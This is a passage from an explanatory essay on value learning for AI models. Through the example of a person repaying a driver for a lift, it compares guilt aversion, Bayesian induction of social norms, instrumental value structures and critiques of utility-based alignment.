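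Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define a version of guilt in which a person minds being blamed rather than causing disappointment. If Dana could make a default look like an envelope lost in the post, she would feel less of this guilt, though the driver would be just as disappointed. Data on debts where the creditor could blame a default on an accident would help distinguish the two kinds of guilt.

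Like a default penalty, guilt produces no borrow-and-repay loop. An assistant with this utility function would decline a worthless lift and accept forgiveness of a debt, but it would also pay people for having high expectations. If a stranger cleaned Dana's windscreen and sincerely expected $5,000, the assistant would pay him, because the guilt from leaving him with nothing would be equivalent to losing $8,850. Most people would first ask whether he was entitled to expect the money, but the formula doesn't account for entitlement.

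### A rule with conditions

An agreement can supply the missing condition. The driver may expect $100 because Dana agreed to pay it, whereas she agreed to nothing with the stranger at the traffic light. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents a learner that infers shared norms of this kind from agents' behaviour in a Markov game (an MDP with several agents). The learner assumes that the agents pursue their own rewards while following those norms.

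In their framework, a norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it hasn't. An obligation has a condition that triggers it, a condition that discharges it, and a deadline. For Dana, the trigger might be that she has agreed to pay c and received the lift, the discharge that she has paid c, and the deadline the moment she walks away. With a single norm, an agent's reward becomes

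R′ = R − P · C · v,

where P is the agent's confidence that the norm is in force, C is how much the agent minds breaking it, and v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If C is $159, Dana pays a $100 debt when she is more than about 63 per cent sure that the norm applies.

The learner updates its belief in each candidate norm by Bayes' rule, treating the other agents as Boltzmann-rational planners who know the norms. Suppose it starts with 5 per cent confidence in "pay what you agreed to pay". With β at 0.05 and C at $159, a payment is about 142 times as likely if the norm is in force as if people care only about money. One payment raises the learner's confidence to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 99.9 per cent. The two payments can come from different borrowers, because the learner assumes everyone follows the same norms.

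Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Cleaners have to clean the river, and farmers have to pay the cleaners in apples. In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms and had to pick them out of 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions.

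The obligation to pay was the norm the newcomer learned badly, with an average confidence of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to chase their cleaners to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such norm existed. A learner watching poor borrowers could likewise mistake their inability to repay for evidence that nobody has to.

The newcomer also learned too many norms. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real ones, but only 32 per cent of the norms it was confident of were real. It sometimes inferred a ban on moving while the river was very dirty, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. It also accepted overlapping rules, because it updated its confidence in each norm separately, so evidence for one did not lower its confidence in the alternatives.

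Three further experiments examined how norms affect a group. Groups with the five norms collected more apples and ruined fewer fields than groups without them. When old agents died and new ones replaced them, a ban on overharvesting persisted even with lifespans of 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600. One likely reason is that every ten steps agents reconsidered which norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway. Agents that started without norms converged on some, but many of these, such as not moving while facing east, served no purpose.

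The norm "pay what you agreed to pay" creates no borrow-and-repay loop, because an agent gains nothing by complying. Neither someone who never borrows nor someone who borrows and repays has broken the rule, so v is zero for both. Taking the worthless lift and paying for it therefore scores −$100, while staying at home scores $0.

A default penalty avoids the loop for the same reason, but the rule is more selective because of its conditions. An assistant that follows the rule would not pay a driver who first mentions money on arrival, because Dana had not agreed to pay. The designer could also write the discharge condition so that a forgiven debt counts as settled. A learner would still have to choose between this rule and broader ones, and "pay what you agreed" does not cover the friend's secret.

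The planning method in the experiments simplifies the formula in a way that would matter for debts, because the agents plan as though obligations had no cost until one arises. They then switch to fulfilling it and receive a reward of 1 when they succeed. That reward resembles a repayment bonus, but it causes no loop because the agents ignore it when deciding whether to take on an obligation. They also ignore what the obligation will cost, so an assistant that planned this way would agree to pay $100 for a lift worth $10, and would then pay it.

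One advantage of the switch is that an agent fulfilling an obligation no longer weighs its ordinary rewards against that obligation, so the size of the debt doesn't affect whether the agent repays. This fits Dana, who repays large debts as reliably as small ones.

Four encounters would distinguish the models discussed so far from one another and from policy choice. In each, Dana knows she will never deal with the other party again, and the payment at stake is $100. "Expects" means the driver is nearly certain she will pay.

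| Encounter | Fears a later loss | Feels guilt | Follows the rule | Policy chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed to pay a perceptive driver, who expects the money | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| She agreed to pay a driver who has to help everyone, and he expects the money | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| She agreed to pay a driverless taxi that accepts people it predicts will pay | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
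| She agreed to nothing, but a perceptive driver helped because he expects the money | Keeps the money | Pays | Keeps the money | Pays |

Real people may have several of these motives at once, in which case a learner could not identify them from a single encounter. It would need to observe repeated encounters and estimate how strong each motive is.

Even a learner that inferred the right rule would not have identified why Dana follows it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan allow that an agent may comply because it minds breaking norms or because complying is useful. In their experiments they set C to a high value, because designers can often build a motive to comply into machines. This is reasonable for an assistant that has to fit into a society, but it doesn't show what Dana cares about.

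### Repaying for the sake of being trusted

Dana might care about repaying only because she wants to be trusted, and want to be trusted only because it gets her lifts. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a learner should infer such chains. People can predict values they have never seen anyone act on. We can be confident, for example, that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because we know he values his health.

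The proposed formula splits the value of an outcome o into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens minus the expected value from x if o doesn't happen. Suppose Miriam would pay $500 to avoid flu, and a vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × $500 = $75 to her, even if its intrinsic value is zero. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

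An IRL algorithm that sees Miriam get vaccinated might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which is the same mistake as giving Dana a repayment bonus. De Font-Reaulx attributes the mistake to representing people's values as a utility function, which ranks outcomes without recording why a person wants them. This criticism is a little too broad, because Q∗ already separates an action's immediate reward from its later effects. An IRL learner could therefore explain the vaccination correctly unless its model omitted the link between vaccination and flu.

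For Dana, the answer depends on which outcome the learner evaluates. Being a person who pays raises her chance of a lift from 10 to 90 per cent, which is worth $800, and costs her $100 nine times in ten. Its net value is $800 − $90 = $710, the difference in expected value between her two policies. So a learner could infer from her wish for lifts that she values being someone who pays.

The formula could not be used to infer that she values paying once she is in town. She has already had the lift, so paying cannot affect whether she gets it, and V is just −$100. De Font-Reaulx also specifies that the probabilities should describe what would happen if someone intervened to bring the outcome about, so the value of paying does not increase because it is evidence that the driver trusted her. The formula can give trustworthiness a value, but it evaluates paying as a causal decision theorist would.

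Paying could still be worthwhile if it affects whether people trust Dana later. Perhaps each default makes her a slightly worse liar, or a little more used to cheating, and future drivers can tell. If one default cut her chance of a lift at the next breakdown by 20 percentage points, her expected loss would be 0.2 × $900 = $180, more than the $100 she saved by not paying. Any drop of more than about 11 points would make paying worthwhile. Unlike the fear of meeting the same driver again, this would give her a reason to pay even a driver who was emigrating.

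A designer could test this explanation by observing Dana on her last journey before she gives up driving. If she repays only to protect her trustworthiness for future breakdowns, she has no reason to pay this time, but a policy chooser would still pay a perceptive driver. The test is imperfect because she might also pay so that people trust her about other things. That concern could also lead her to keep the friend's secret, and a learner that modeled this concern could predict that choice without having seen her keep a secret.

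De Font-Reaulx proposes this structure without testing it on behaviour, and a learner would need a good model of Dana's beliefs about what leads to what. The formula also doesn't specify what an assistant should do when those beliefs are false. If someone smokes only because she thinks it harmless, an assistant has to decide whether to help her get cigarettes. Likewise, if Dana pays because she wrongly expects to meet the driver again, an assistant that knows she won't could withhold the payment, pay as she wishes, or tell her about the mistake and let her decide.

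### What a utility function leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the assumption, made in most of these models, that a single number can represent everything a person cares about. They point out that ordinary reward functions can't easily express a desire to keep a promise. The designer has to make the state record whether Dana made a promise and what it was. Otherwise, the reward function can't distinguish paying $100 to a creditor from giving $100 to a stranger.

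A utility function over whole histories can represent promises, but it is too flexible to learn without further restrictions, since it allows absurd explanations like those Armstrong and Mindermann described. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour more structured descriptions, such as temporal logic, which can express requirements like "after agreeing, pay before leaving". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner infers obligations of this kind.

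They also object that researchers use "reward" for different things, including what a person wants for its own sake and what is useful to her for getting something else. If a learner outputs "repaying: $159", the figure could reflect guilt, the trouble Dana expects if she meets the driver again, or her interest in staying trustworthy. An assistant should treat these differently when the driver emigrates or forgives the debt.

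Some people may also not put a dollar value on honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an alternative in which a person judges her options by separate standards, such as honesty and cost, weighs those judgments against each other if she can, and then decides. Someone who regards default as dishonest might repay debts of $100 and $800 without asking how much her honesty is worth. If a learner assumes that she does put a dollar value on honesty, the value it infers would rise with every larger debt she repays, as it did for Dana.

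This alternative would also generalise differently. A learner that represented Dana's standard as "honesty" could apply it to selling a secret, even though a secret isn't a debt. But concepts like honesty are hard to reduce to a list of observable features, and choices alone may reveal too little about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest taking approximate meanings from large language models and using them within a more structured model of how people decide. If Dana pays because it is her best policy, however, such a learner would wrongly infer that she cares about honesty.

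Their account of limited thinking may be more useful for her. They recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which narrows the range of mistakes a learner has to consider. Suppose again that half of all drivers are perceptive and half guess at random. Paying only the perceptive drivers would earn Dana $655 per breakdown on average, and paying every driver earns her $630. If judging each driver takes more than $25 worth of effort, she does better to pay everyone. A learner that accounted for this would not treat her payments to the guessers as proof that she values repaying.

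Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than try to satisfy one person's preferences. An assistant that handles Dana's money might then pay whatever she had agreed to pay, for the same reason a good accountant would, without first finding out why she repays. This would protect drivers as well as Dana, and avoid many of the errors that a false repayment bonus causes. But the assistant would still have to know what she wants when it decides which lifts to accept, and she might reasonably object if it spent her money to meet a standard she had never endorsed.
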